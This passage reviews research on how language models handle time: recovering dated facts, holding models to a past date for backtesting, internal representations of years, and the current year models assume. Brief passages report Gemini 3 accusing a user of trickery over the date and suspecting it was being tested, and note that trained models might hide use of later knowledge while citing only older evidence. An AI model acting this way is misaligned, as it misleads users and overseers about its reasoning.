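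Several checks suggest that fine-tuning didn't work by teaching the model new facts. No Wikipedia page supplied both training and test questions, and the gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. The gain didn't come from learning the question format either, because training on answers from random years didn't shift the model towards the present. Prompting the model to answer as of 2022 worked almost as well as fine-tuning, though the prompt contained no answers about the test subjects. But the prompt changed both the stated year and the examples, so the table doesn't show how much the year alone contributed.

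The method could also set the model to an earlier year. After fine-tuning to 2010, the model scored up to 2.8 times as high as the original on the answers for that year. The model was easiest to set to 2019, which suggests that it had learned more about that year than about 2022.

These results make it likely that Llama 2 had learned some facts together with their dates but didn't use the dates by default. They don't show that a model can learn when facts were true without a temporal signal. The questions come from tables that give the date in the same row as the answer, so if the training data included such tables, the text supplied the date. Facts that appear mostly in undated sentences might be harder to elicit, but Zhao and colleagues tested only facts from dated tables.

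Even the best version scored only 27.9 on the answers for 2022. The model probably lacked some of the facts it missed, and these methods may have failed to retrieve others that it had. Successfully moving a model to another year is therefore stronger evidence that it had knowledge of that year than a failed attempt is that it didn't.

### Asking a model to forget the future

To answer as of 2015, a model must find what was true then and leave out everything it learned about later years. Researchers need this for backtesting, where they have a model forecast events that have already happened so they can score it immediately. DatedGPT was built for this kind of test.

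*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that tell a model to act as if its knowledge ended on a given date. Its factual, semantic and counterfactual questions covered different kinds of information for the model to ignore, and the results showed both potential and limitations. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) says that such prompts fail when information from after that date is a cause of the answer rather than the answer itself. For example, a model told to answer as a 2019 observer should say that the next Summer Olympics will take place in 2020. It may say 2021 if it still uses what it learned about the pandemic, even though the question doesn't mention the pandemic.

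Better prompts reduce the problem. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested, on three models, two prompts that include a recall step, and both worked better than asking directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The gains were largest on the counterfactual questions, where the later information is only causally related to the answer.

The wording and position of the instruction can also matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models mentioned fewer later facts when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. They conclude that a prompt steers a model towards a period without making it check whether each fact belongs there. The effect of position is stronger evidence than the effect of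 wording, because "assume today is" doesn't explicitly forbid using later information.

Models differ in how much later knowledge they use when a prompt sets an earlier date. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) asked three models to forecast 1,942 events that had happened before the models' cutoffs, using only a prompt to hold them to an earlier date. They split the explanation for each forecast into claims, checked whether each claim was public knowledge by that date, and weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast. If three claims carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence, and only the last was not yet public, the explanation's leakage is 10% rather than a third.

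Average leakage was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 events from after the models' cutoffs, which none of them could remember, it was between 0.2% and 0.6%. This lower rate shows how often the method flags a claim by mistake or catches an invented one, so most of the leakage on the earlier events probably came from memory.

Letting the models search the web, with a filter for pages from before the date, increased leakage to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. It also raised leakage to between 16.7% and 18.5% on the events that the models couldn't remember, so the search results must have contained later information. Many pages have unreliable dates, and others change after publication. A wrong timestamp does the same kind of harm here as it does in training. When a separate step checked every claim and removed those that relied on later information before the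 final forecast, leakage on the earlier events fell to between 0.8% and 1.8%.

### Training a model to respect a date

In May 2026 two teams trained models to answer using only what was known by a past date, without a separate checking step. Neither tried to erase later facts from the model. Zhang and Stadie argue that a fact too late for one question may be valid evidence for another with a later date, so the model has to keep the fact and learn when to use it.

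Ding and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to judge whether answers relied on facts from after a cutoff date. Each training example contained a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrote a critique identifying any facts from after the cutoff and a verdict on whether the answer was allowed. The Qwen models learned to produce both. In the test, they answered questions directly, without writing a critique.

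Zhang and Stadie used reinforcement learning on two newer Qwen models, which had to rank shares, estimate athletes' salaries and predict court decisions. Each answer had to include a list of dated claims. For every question, the training program sampled a group of answers and counted the claims from after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contained such a claim, every answer received a reward of

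exp(−0.5 × *n*),

where *n* is its own number of late claims. The reward is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. Only when the whole group was free of late claims did the reward depend on the quality of the forecasts. A simple sum of the two rewards didn't work, because differences in forecast quality drowned out the penalty for late claims.

| Training method and model | What the percentage counts | Date prompt only | After training |
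|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques, Qwen2.5-7B | answers that gave the later outcome | 76.75% | 0.75% |
| Critiques, Qwen2.5-14B | answers that gave the later outcome | 69.8% | 5.8% |
| Critiques, Qwen2.5-7B | late claims in encyclopedia-style text | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| Critiques, Qwen2.5-14B | late claims in encyclopedia-style text | 23.3% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B | late claims: shares, salaries, court cases | 5.4%, 8.1%, 2.2% | 2.5%, 3.7%, 0.7% |
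| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-35B | late claims: shares, salaries, court cases | 12.7%, 11.9%, 2.1% | 2.4%, 1.7%, 0.6% |

The most striking result, the fall from 76.75% to 0.75%, is also the hardest to interpret, because the cutoffs in these questions were 1, 14 or 30 days before the event and the true outcome was never an allowed answer. A model that had learned to withhold outcomes regardless of the date would also score close to zero. A better test would also include questions with a cutoff after the event, to check that the model still gave the outcome.

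The measure also counts a lucky or well-informed guess as leakage. With only a prompt, GPT-5.4 gave the true outcome 49.6% of the time when the cutoff was one day before the event and 7.2% when it was 30 days before. Some of the one-day answers may have been reasonable forecasts, because events are usually easier to predict a day ahead than a month ahead. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate was still 40.5% at 30 days.

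The encyclopedia-style text is a fairer test because the model has to include earlier facts as well as leave out later ones. The improvement was smaller, but the share of correct claims also rose, from 61.7% to 66.2% in the smaller model, so that model wasn't simply avoiding facts. Ding and colleagues also trained a version on critiques that checked whether claims were true but ignored their dates. Its leakage was 22.0%, about the same as without training. The improvement therefore depended on training examples that linked facts to dates, which supports the broader claim about temporal signals. In this case, the signal came after pretraining and changed how the model used facts it had already learned.

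The reinforcement-learning results are less dramatic, partly because they count single claims instead of whole answers and because the models started from lower rates. As in their earlier study, Zhang and Stadie included events from after the models' cutoffs, which the models could not have learned about. The checker found leakage of at most 0.7% on those events, so its errors don't explain all the later facts about shares and salaries that the trained models still mentioned.

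It is harder to know whether the trained models stopped using later knowledge or only stopped citing it. The reward depends on the claims in the written answer, so a model could rank shares using later knowledge of which ones rose but list only older evidence, and the program would count no late claims. This is a serious possibility in the share test because it covers December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic upset the market in ways that hardly anyone could have predicted from earlier company results. On a scale where 0.5 means no correlation with the true ranking, the trained Qwen3-30B scored 0.625 for this period. The untrained model scored 0.476 on shares whose results it couldn't have seen.

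Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to genuine forecasting from earlier evidence. But the two sets of shares come from different periods, so one may have been easier to rank. The larger model's score fell from 0.690 to 0.630 with training, as expected if the training removed some of the remembered outcomes, but perhaps not all. Counting late claims can't detect any that remain, because a model can use a remembered outcome without writing it down.

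## How years and dated facts are represented inside models

The experiments with Llama 2 suggested that a model can learn some facts together with their dates even without timestamps attached to its training text. Researchers have since looked for those dates in the activations of Llama 2 and similar models, and probes recover them easily. Interventions, which are better evidence, show that a year in the question changes a model's internal state, which in turn affects the answer.

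### Reading a date from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected three sets of names and titles with known dates. The first contains 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the second contains 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name or title through Llama 2 and recorded the activations at the last token in every layer. Then they trained a linear probe to predict the date as a weighted sum of those activations, and tested it on names and titles it had not been trained on.

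The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true dates that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average date scores 0.

| Llama 2 version | Year of death | Release date | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 13 billion | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 70 billion | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

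Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes did little or no better than linear ones. Putting a question about the date before the name also made little difference, so the activations carry information about the date even without it.

Gurnee and Tegmark caution that the model may not use the information a probe reads from it. The probe may even create the timeline itself. If a model had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each century, with no order among them, a probe could still predict dates quite well by weighting each feature by the middle year of its century.

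To test for this, they left everyone from one century out of the probe's training, so that it couldn't learn a weight for that century. Their error measure is the share of other names whose predicted dates fall closer to a person's true date than that person's own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when the century was missing. This counts against simple century labels, though they note that labels for periods with other boundaries could still explain the result.

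*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much of this accuracy requires a language model. It used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The average of the vectors for the words in a person's name predicted their year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, on the same people that Gurnee and Tegmark used. A name alone can hint at when someone lived. For example, Blanche of Castile suggests the Middle Ages even to someone who has never heard of her.

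Barenholtz also tried a single vector for each person, computed from the links between Wikipedia articles and the words around those links. These vectors were available for 63% of the people, and on that group they matched the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama's advantage over the plain word vectors came mostly from placing people in the right century. Within a century, every method ordered people poorly.

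Llama 2 may still have a finer timeline, but these results show that a high R² over three thousand years is weak evidence for one. A model has to distinguish 2012 from 2019 to answer a question about Cristiano Ronaldo's club. A person's year of death also never changes, so a model can store it as a permanent fact, like a birthplace. Recovering it with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model can give different answers for different years.

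### The shape of a series of years

How models represent the year itself is more relevant, because a dated question contains a year. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examines activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. The years lie along a single curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position.

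The curve probably comes from a regularity in ordinary text. As Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found, how often two years appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. They describe the strength of the association as roughly

C(Δ) = exp(−Δ/σ),

where Δ is the interval and σ sets how quickly the association fades. C is close to the logarithm of how many times more often the two years appear together than they would by chance. If σ were 20 years, for example, C would be 0.78 for two years that are five years apart, and they would appear together about 2.3 times as often as chance predicts. For two years a century apart, C would be 0.007, which is practically the chance level.

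Karkada and colleagues proved that word vectors learned from such counts vary in waves along the series of years. The strongest wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. The remaining waves are weaker and shorter. Together, the waves trace the kind of curve that appears in language models. A linear probe can recover the year by combining them, and it becomes more precise with each wave it includes.

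Months of the year form a circle for the same reason that years form a curve, and they still formed one after the team deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the season, which is enough to put the months in order. If years work the same way, as the theory implies, the names of politicians and events could order them even without sentences that mention two years.

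Models don't space the years evenly, though. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Of three formulas for the distance between two years, the one that best fitted most models' ratings was

d(*i*, *j*) = |log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*||

for years on the same side of a reference year *R*, which the team fixed at 2025. With natural logarithms, this gives a distance of 2.4 between 1915 and 2015 but only 0.22 between 1525 and 1625, although both pairs are a century apart. Models that turn text into vectors for search showed a similar pattern, with years in the distant past and future packed closely together. The team suggests that texts describe fewer distinct events for future years. A model may therefore find it easier to keep 2012 and 2019 apart than 1612 and 1619.

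The same experiments show that models represent years differently from ordinary numbers. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons tested responded much more strongly to a number when it was labelled as a year than when it was labelled as a number. In many of the models, probes found ordinary numerical distance in the early layers and distance from the reference year only in later ones.

It is less clear whether an orderly series of years helps a model. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) measured how well linear probes could read dates from different models and how well those models did at tasks such as date arithmetic. The correlation between the two was 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.10 in Hausa, which has far less training text. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. A better model could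 represent dates in a more orderly way and be better at arithmetic without one causing the other.

### Switching off neurons, heads and features

Gurnee and Tegmark also began to test whether models use the dates that can be read from their activations. In the smallest Llama 2, they found a neuron whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that ended in "was written in 19", so that the next token would determine the decade, and fixed the neuron at different values. Changing this one neuron's value was enough to change the predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book.

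They then set the neuron to zero and looked for the places in Wikipedia articles where the model's loss rose most. Of the top ten, two were digits of a year and seven were parts of titles, such as the name of an album. This suggests that the neuron doesn't simply store dates. Perhaps the model uses the time period to guess the title, or perhaps the neuron has another role in text about music.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for parts of a model that matter for facts that change. They studied attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each of three models they identified one or two heads that were important for almost all the dated questions they analysed but not for undated ones. They called these temporal heads, set their output to zero, and measured the probability of the right answer among the candidates:

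| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts (%) | Undated facts (%) | General trivia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Removing these heads specifically damaged recall of dated facts, as one would expect if they carry information about time. When asked for South Korea's president in a given year, Llama 2 without the heads gave more probability to presidents from other years. The confusion was greatest around the changes of office in 2002–03 and 2007–08.

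But the size of the fall varies widely between kinds of fact. Almost all of the fall in Phi-3-mini comes from questions about defence budgets, where the figure dropped from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without those questions, the average falls only from 29.1% to 28.4%. In Llama 2, about half of the fall comes from questions about each country's most successful film of the year. The figure for presidents fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, and for athletes' teams from 41.9% to 40.0%. The heads contribute to dated recall, but a model that still gives the right president a probability of 75.6% must have other ways of using the year.

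Two further tests make it unlikely that the heads respond only to digits. The heads also appeared, less strongly, when the prompt used "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". They did not appear for undated questions that contained numbers, such as how many sides a triangle has.

Park and colleagues also used a head to correct an answer. They averaged its activity over prompts about a year for which Llama 2 gave the right answer, then added that average to a prompt about the same year that the model had answered incorrectly. In their published example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. When they repeated this with every head in the model, one of the two temporal heads succeeded most often.

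Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, studied the MLPs instead, the part of each layer that transforms each token's state separately. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they used transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate the MLP with features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. In Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they found 31 features that were active for every year from 2020 to 2024. These responded to general patterns such as four-digit numbers that represent years.

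They reversed the activations of those 31 features, and compared the effect with doing the same to 31 random ones. The scores are for questions that named the year:

| Year in the question | F1, unchanged | F1, 31 time features reversed | F1, 31 random features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.736 |
| 2021 | 0.914 | 0.379 | 0.828 |
| 2022 | 0.917 | 0.302 | 0.813 |
| 2023 | 0.925 | 0.357 | 0.803 |
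| 2024 | 0.903 | 0.493 | 0.779 |

This effect is much larger than that of removing the temporal heads, but the two aren't comparable because Govindan and colleagues reversed the features instead of only removing them, and measured F1 against answers the models had generated. Some of the loss reflects general disruption, since reversing random features lowered the scores too. On arithmetic problems and common-sense questions, reversing the time-related features had no overall effect on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.2 but a large one on Qwen3, so the Qwen3 features can't be specific to time.

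The intervention also shifted Gemma's answers away from the named year. When the question named 2020, the model initially gave the answer for that year a probability 0.052 higher than that of the answer it gave when the question used a phrase such as "most recently" instead. After the reversal, the probability of the 2020 answer was 0.035 lower than that of the other answer. Intervening on random features hardly changed the difference.

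Adding a year was harder than removing one. Govindan and colleagues identified about 40 features specific to each year and amplified them while the model answered a question that didn't name the year. For 2022, this raised F1 from 0.020 to 0.151, still far below the 0.416 the model reached when the question named 2022. They suspect they amplified the features at too many tokens, and that the original wording still biased the answer towards the present.

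### From the year to the answer

These interventions identify which parts of a model matter, but not how the year determines the answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, from November 2026, follows the information through four models with seven to eight billion parameters. All the questions put the year first. For example, the answer to "In 2015, Theresa May held the position of" is Home Secretary, and changing only the year to 2017 makes the answer Prime Minister.

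The researchers first stopped different parts of the question from attending to the year, over nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the person's name in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, as did blocking it from the last word, "of", in the middle and later layers. Blocking it from the words in between made little difference. The year therefore reaches the answer by two main routes, one through the name and one directly to the last word.

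On the first route, attention copies information about the year to the name. To test the effect, the researchers ran the question with 2015 and with 2017, then replaced the state at the last token of the name, "May", in the 2017 run with the state from the 2015 run. This raised the score of the 2015 answer and lowered that of the 2017 answer, while answers for other years hardly changed. At the most effective layer, the score of the transferred year's answer rose by 59% to 77% of the difference between the two runs for questions about positions, and by 29% to 50% for questions about sports teams.

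The state at "May" is mostly specific to this person in 2015, rather than a general representation of the person plus a general representation of 2015. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between the 2015 and 2017 states over other people and added it to the 2017 state at "May". They also blocked every other path from the year, so that the model could get it only from the altered state. Substituting the true 2015 state closed between 24% and 38% of the gap between the two answers, while adding the average difference closed at most 10%. What the model has learned about other people in 2015 therefore explains only a small part of the state.

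The words "held the position of" then influence which attention heads copy information from the name to the last word. When the researchers removed what the heads most sensitive to those words had copied from the name, the model's first choice changed in 52% to 67% of questions. Doing the same with comparable random heads changed it in 8% to 12%, and with the heads most sensitive to the year in 2% to 5%. This last result is compatible with the evidence for temporal heads, because Park and colleagues removed everything those heads contributed, including anything they copied from the year itself.

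On the second route, the last word receives information directly from the year. Transferring only this information from the 2015 run to the 2017 run closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two answers, but at most 1% when the researchers also held the MLPs at the last word to their original 2017 outputs. The MLPs, mainly those in the upper layers, turn the bare year into a preference for one answer.

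The effects of the two routes are nearly additive, and the models use both routes for most questions. Together, the routes account for 69% to 90% of the year's influence on the answer. In all four models, the route through the name contributes more for political positions (64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect) than for sports teams (20% to 46%).

This is the clearest example of a time-indexed representation in a model trained without timestamps, because the state at the name varies with the year and changes the output. It can't be used to estimate how common such representations are, because the researchers kept only questions for which a model gave correct, different answers for at least two years. They also always put the year before the name. These models process text from left to right, so if the year came last, the state at the name couldn't contain it and the first route wouldn't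 work. The result also covers only English questions and one range of model sizes.

### The time signal in undated text

These findings show that models can tie at least some knowledge to time even if developers don't attach dates to the training text. The models were trained without time prefixes, yet a year in the question can change the model's internal state at a person's name and make it answer with a different office.

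But the models did receive a temporal signal from ordinary text. A few sentences name a year, biographies and tables list people's jobs with dates, and articles mention politicians together with their contemporaries. Barenholtz's word vectors recover much of the information about when people lived from such associations alone. Several features that Govindan and colleagues found in Gemma 2 also responded to topics from a period rather than to the year number, including one for the coronavirus pandemic. This information is about the period a text describes, unlike the trace left by training order.

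None of these studies includes a model trained without any temporal signal, so they can't show that time-indexed representations would arise in one. Such a model would be difficult to make. A developer could delete every year from the training text, but the experiment with months suggests that the remaining words would still indicate much of the chronological order. Deleting those words too would remove many of the people and events in the dated facts, and the grammar would still link some years to the past or future tense.

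The results therefore fit a weaker version of the claim, that models tie knowledge to time when the text gives enough evidence about time. Timestamps could still help. In the head-removal experiment, the unmodified models gave the right answer an average probability of only 22% to 35% on dated facts, compared with about 60% on undated ones. The questions differ in more than their dates, so this gap can't be attributed to missing information about time alone. Timestamps would probably help most with facts that ordinary text rarely dates, which the tracing experiment is least likely to include.

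## What a model takes the current year to be

Verb tense gives clues about when a text was written, even if the text has no timestamp. People write "In 2019 there was" after 2019 and "In 2030 there will be" before 2030. In August 2026, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford published *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, which tests what models learn from such clues and what happens when the training data changes. They found that models trained without timestamps have a default present, a year that serves as "now" when the prompt gives no date. A prompt can often change the year a model states, but the model's verb tenses still fit a year close to the default.

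### Two measures of the present

The first measure is the verb year, the first year for which a model gives past verb forms a lower probability than present and future forms. To find it, the team gave the model prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". Present and future forms count together because "In 2025 there is" can begin a sentence about an election scheduled for later that year.

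The second is the stated year, which a model gives when asked. The team used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" or "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most probable answer to each, and averaged the answers.

The switch in tense doesn't depend on one phrase. It also appeared with six other openings, and with twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was/is celebratory in 2019".

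### Where the two years come from

In 13 base models, which were pretrained but not trained further, the verb year differed from the final year of the training data by 0.85 years on average. It matched that year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was one year late in one.

Averaging could explain why models mostly err toward too early a year. Suppose a collection ends in December 2023 and contains 100 sentences that begin "In 2022 there". People wrote 60 of them during or before 2022, in the present or future tense, and 40 in 2023, in the past tense. The model will then use the present or future tense for 2022 more often than the past, so its verb year is 2022 at the latest, although its data runs to the end of 2023.

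The 13 models amount to fewer than 13 independent tests, because five trained on much the same collection and three are Llama models with the same cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues also report that the verb year predicts when a model's training data ends better than the perplexity method for finding effective cutoffs, which was off by 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which dates only a model's Wikipedia text.

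OLMo2, a family of open models, allows a closer look because its developers published the training data. Pretraining had two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated mixture. The team counted verbs in samples from both stages and worked out the verb year that the counts alone would give:

| Source of the verb year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
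| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of "In [year] there" followed by a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of a year and a verb in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' verb years moved when the data changed, stayed within a narrow range during each stage, and persisted through the later stages of training. The counts moved in the same direction as the verb years, so the tenses in the text are the obvious explanation. This isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the two mixtures also differ in quality and subject, and the team didn't pretrain a model on altered text.

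During pretraining, OLMo2 did not consistently state the same year. Its average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 5%, and in one case its answers to the ten prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction tuning, both model sizes answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of more than 50%.

The 2023 in that result could have come from the pretraining data, where it was the last year, or from the instruction data, where it was the most frequent year. To find out which, the team repeated the instruction tuning of the one-billion-parameter model with altered data. One version removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. Eight others kept all the examples but added a constant, between −35 and +200, to the four-digit numbers.

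With the normal data, the model output 2023 for every prompt, with a probability of 47.5%. With the years removed, it output 2021 for every prompt, with a probability of 19%. When the years were shifted, the output year moved by the same amount in seven of the eight models and by one year more in the other.

Instruction tuning therefore teaches the model to give one consistent answer, even if the examples contain no years. Any years they do contain determine which answer it gives. The answer of 2021 could not have come from a four-digit year in the instruction data. It probably came from pretraining, though the remaining examples may still have mentioned products or events from around that time.

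### Trying to move the present

Van Adrichem and colleagues next tried to set the small OLMo2 model to other years. One method was a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's conversation, which read "The current year is" followed by the target. Another was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to alter a particular association. They made separate edits for the stated year and the verb year. Each cell below gives the stated year first and the verb year second:

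| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit for the stated year | Edit for the verb year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
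| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

A test of the system prompt covered all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, while the verb year matched it in six cases (1.7%). The verb year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target.

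This version of the model was fine-tuned with a system prompt that always gave the year as 2023, yet it apparently learned to copy whatever year the prompt contained. Without that training, the model's answer matched the year in the prompt in only 50.7% of cases.

The verb year can hide a partial effect, because it records only the first year in which the past tense falls behind. The team also scored the tenses for all 351 years against the ideal pattern for each target, which is the past tense before the target year and the present or future from then on. The score is an average loss, so lower is better. With the target 2223, the verb year was 2023. If the past tense had stayed behind for all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, each of those years would have added at least 0.69 (ln 2) to the total, making the average at least 0.39. The model trained with a system prompt scored 0.38 and the one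 trained without it scored 0.30, so the past tense must have moved back ahead in some of those years. The prompt probably contributed, since a model edited to state 2223 scored 0.73 when tested without a prompt. At least for distant targets, the 1.7% figure therefore understates how much the verbs changed.

Shifted fine-tuning matched the verb year to the target only for 2029. The verb year moved most of the way to 2041 and 2058, but it did not move toward any of the past targets. The difference may come from the pretraining data, which contains many sentences that put 1995 in the past. A relatively short fine-tuning would have to overcome them. The data contains few sentences about 2035, so some past-tense examples can be enough to make the model treat that year as past. The shift to 2223 may have failed because most of the years in the instruction data landed near 2223, and few landed in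 the decades after 2023.

The manipulation is also crude, because adding 35 to a year turns a sentence about 2023 into one about 2058 but leaves its politicians and products unchanged. Fine-tuning on text written in another period might work better.

The edit for the verb year brought it within six years of every target, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. The edit for the stated year changed that year but not the verb year. A developer could presumably apply both edits to the same model, but the team didn't report trying this. Any other behaviour that depends on the present might need its own edit.

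### Larger models

The experiments with altered data all used a one-billion-parameter model. The prompting test needs no training, so the team could repeat it on larger ones:

| Model | Stated year matches target (%) | Verb year matches target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6 | 31.1 |
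| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100.0 | 53.3 |

No model followed the prompt reliably on both measures, and the best result for the verb year was 53.3%. But the pattern was much less clear than in the small OLMo2 model, and in two models the verbs matched the target more often than the stated year did. Size also predicted performance poorly, although the largest Qwen model did far better than the others in its family. The tests included no model above 27 billion parameters, so the models that most people use today might behave differently.

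Some evidence suggests a similar mismatch in bigger models, though it concerns the knowledge cutoff they state rather than the current year. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. xAI's Grok-4 answered questions about events up to late 2024 well, but when asked directly it gave November 2023 as its cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its answers didn't deteriorate until the questions reached September 2023.

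Google's Gemini 3, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when told that it was 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a case in which the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026. In its written reasoning, the model treated this as a further sign that the search results were simulated and that it was being tested. The post adds that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. People shared these anecdotes because they were strange, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

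### Different mechanisms inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the source of each measure in the activations of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo2. For the verbs, they ran the model on two prompts with different years. At the last token of the year, they copied the activation along a single direction from one run into the other. They had used a trained search to find the direction that best switched the tense when copied. Copying switched the tense in layers 4 to 22.

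A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years required the same tense anyway. The search found no such direction in a model with random weights. In early layers, the swap worked even when the number came from a sum such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is", with over 90% success in five layers, but the success rate had fallen to 8% by layer 28. The early layers therefore seem to encode that a number looks like a year, and the later layers seem to encode whether it is used as a date.

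The team then switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time. The model's choice of tense depended mainly on early layers at the year and later layers at the last word, much like its recall of dated facts. To study which year the model gives as the current one, the team used four wordings, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", each tried with ten different sets of examples in front. The parts that mattered changed with the wording, and the first token often mattered most even when it was unrelated to time.

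They conclude that the two measures rely on different mechanisms. That is probably right, but some difference is inevitable because the verb prompt contains a year for the model to start from and a question about the current year doesn't. They also didn't run the search for a single direction on the stated year, so the two measures could share a mechanism that switching off layers doesn't reveal.

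The direction they found controls whether the model treats a given year as past or as present and future, but it does not represent the present itself. A model could make this distinction without storing a current year, if it had learned a tense for each year. The word counts show that this is possible, because a table of counts has a verb year without representing the present.

Two further tests fit this simpler explanation. In one, the team replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". A model that compared the event's date with a stored present should use the future tense for events after its training data ended. OLMo2 preferred the past tense for all 29 events, including the 2028 Olympics.

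In the other test, the models had to name the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data for only 4% of the prompts. For 81%, they gave an answer that had been correct earlier, which again looks like averaging. The seven-billion-parameter base model uses verbs in a way that points to 2024, gives 2016 as the current year, and recalls facts that don't point to any single year.

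### What changes when a label arrives later

An undated model's training data gives it a default present, or several that roughly agree, and these don't advance with the calendar. A model with a verb year of 2023 will tend to write about 2024 as the present or future for as long as people use it. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, is a more extreme case. When asked about 2026, it draws on that text and describes a world of steamships and penny novels, as The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports.

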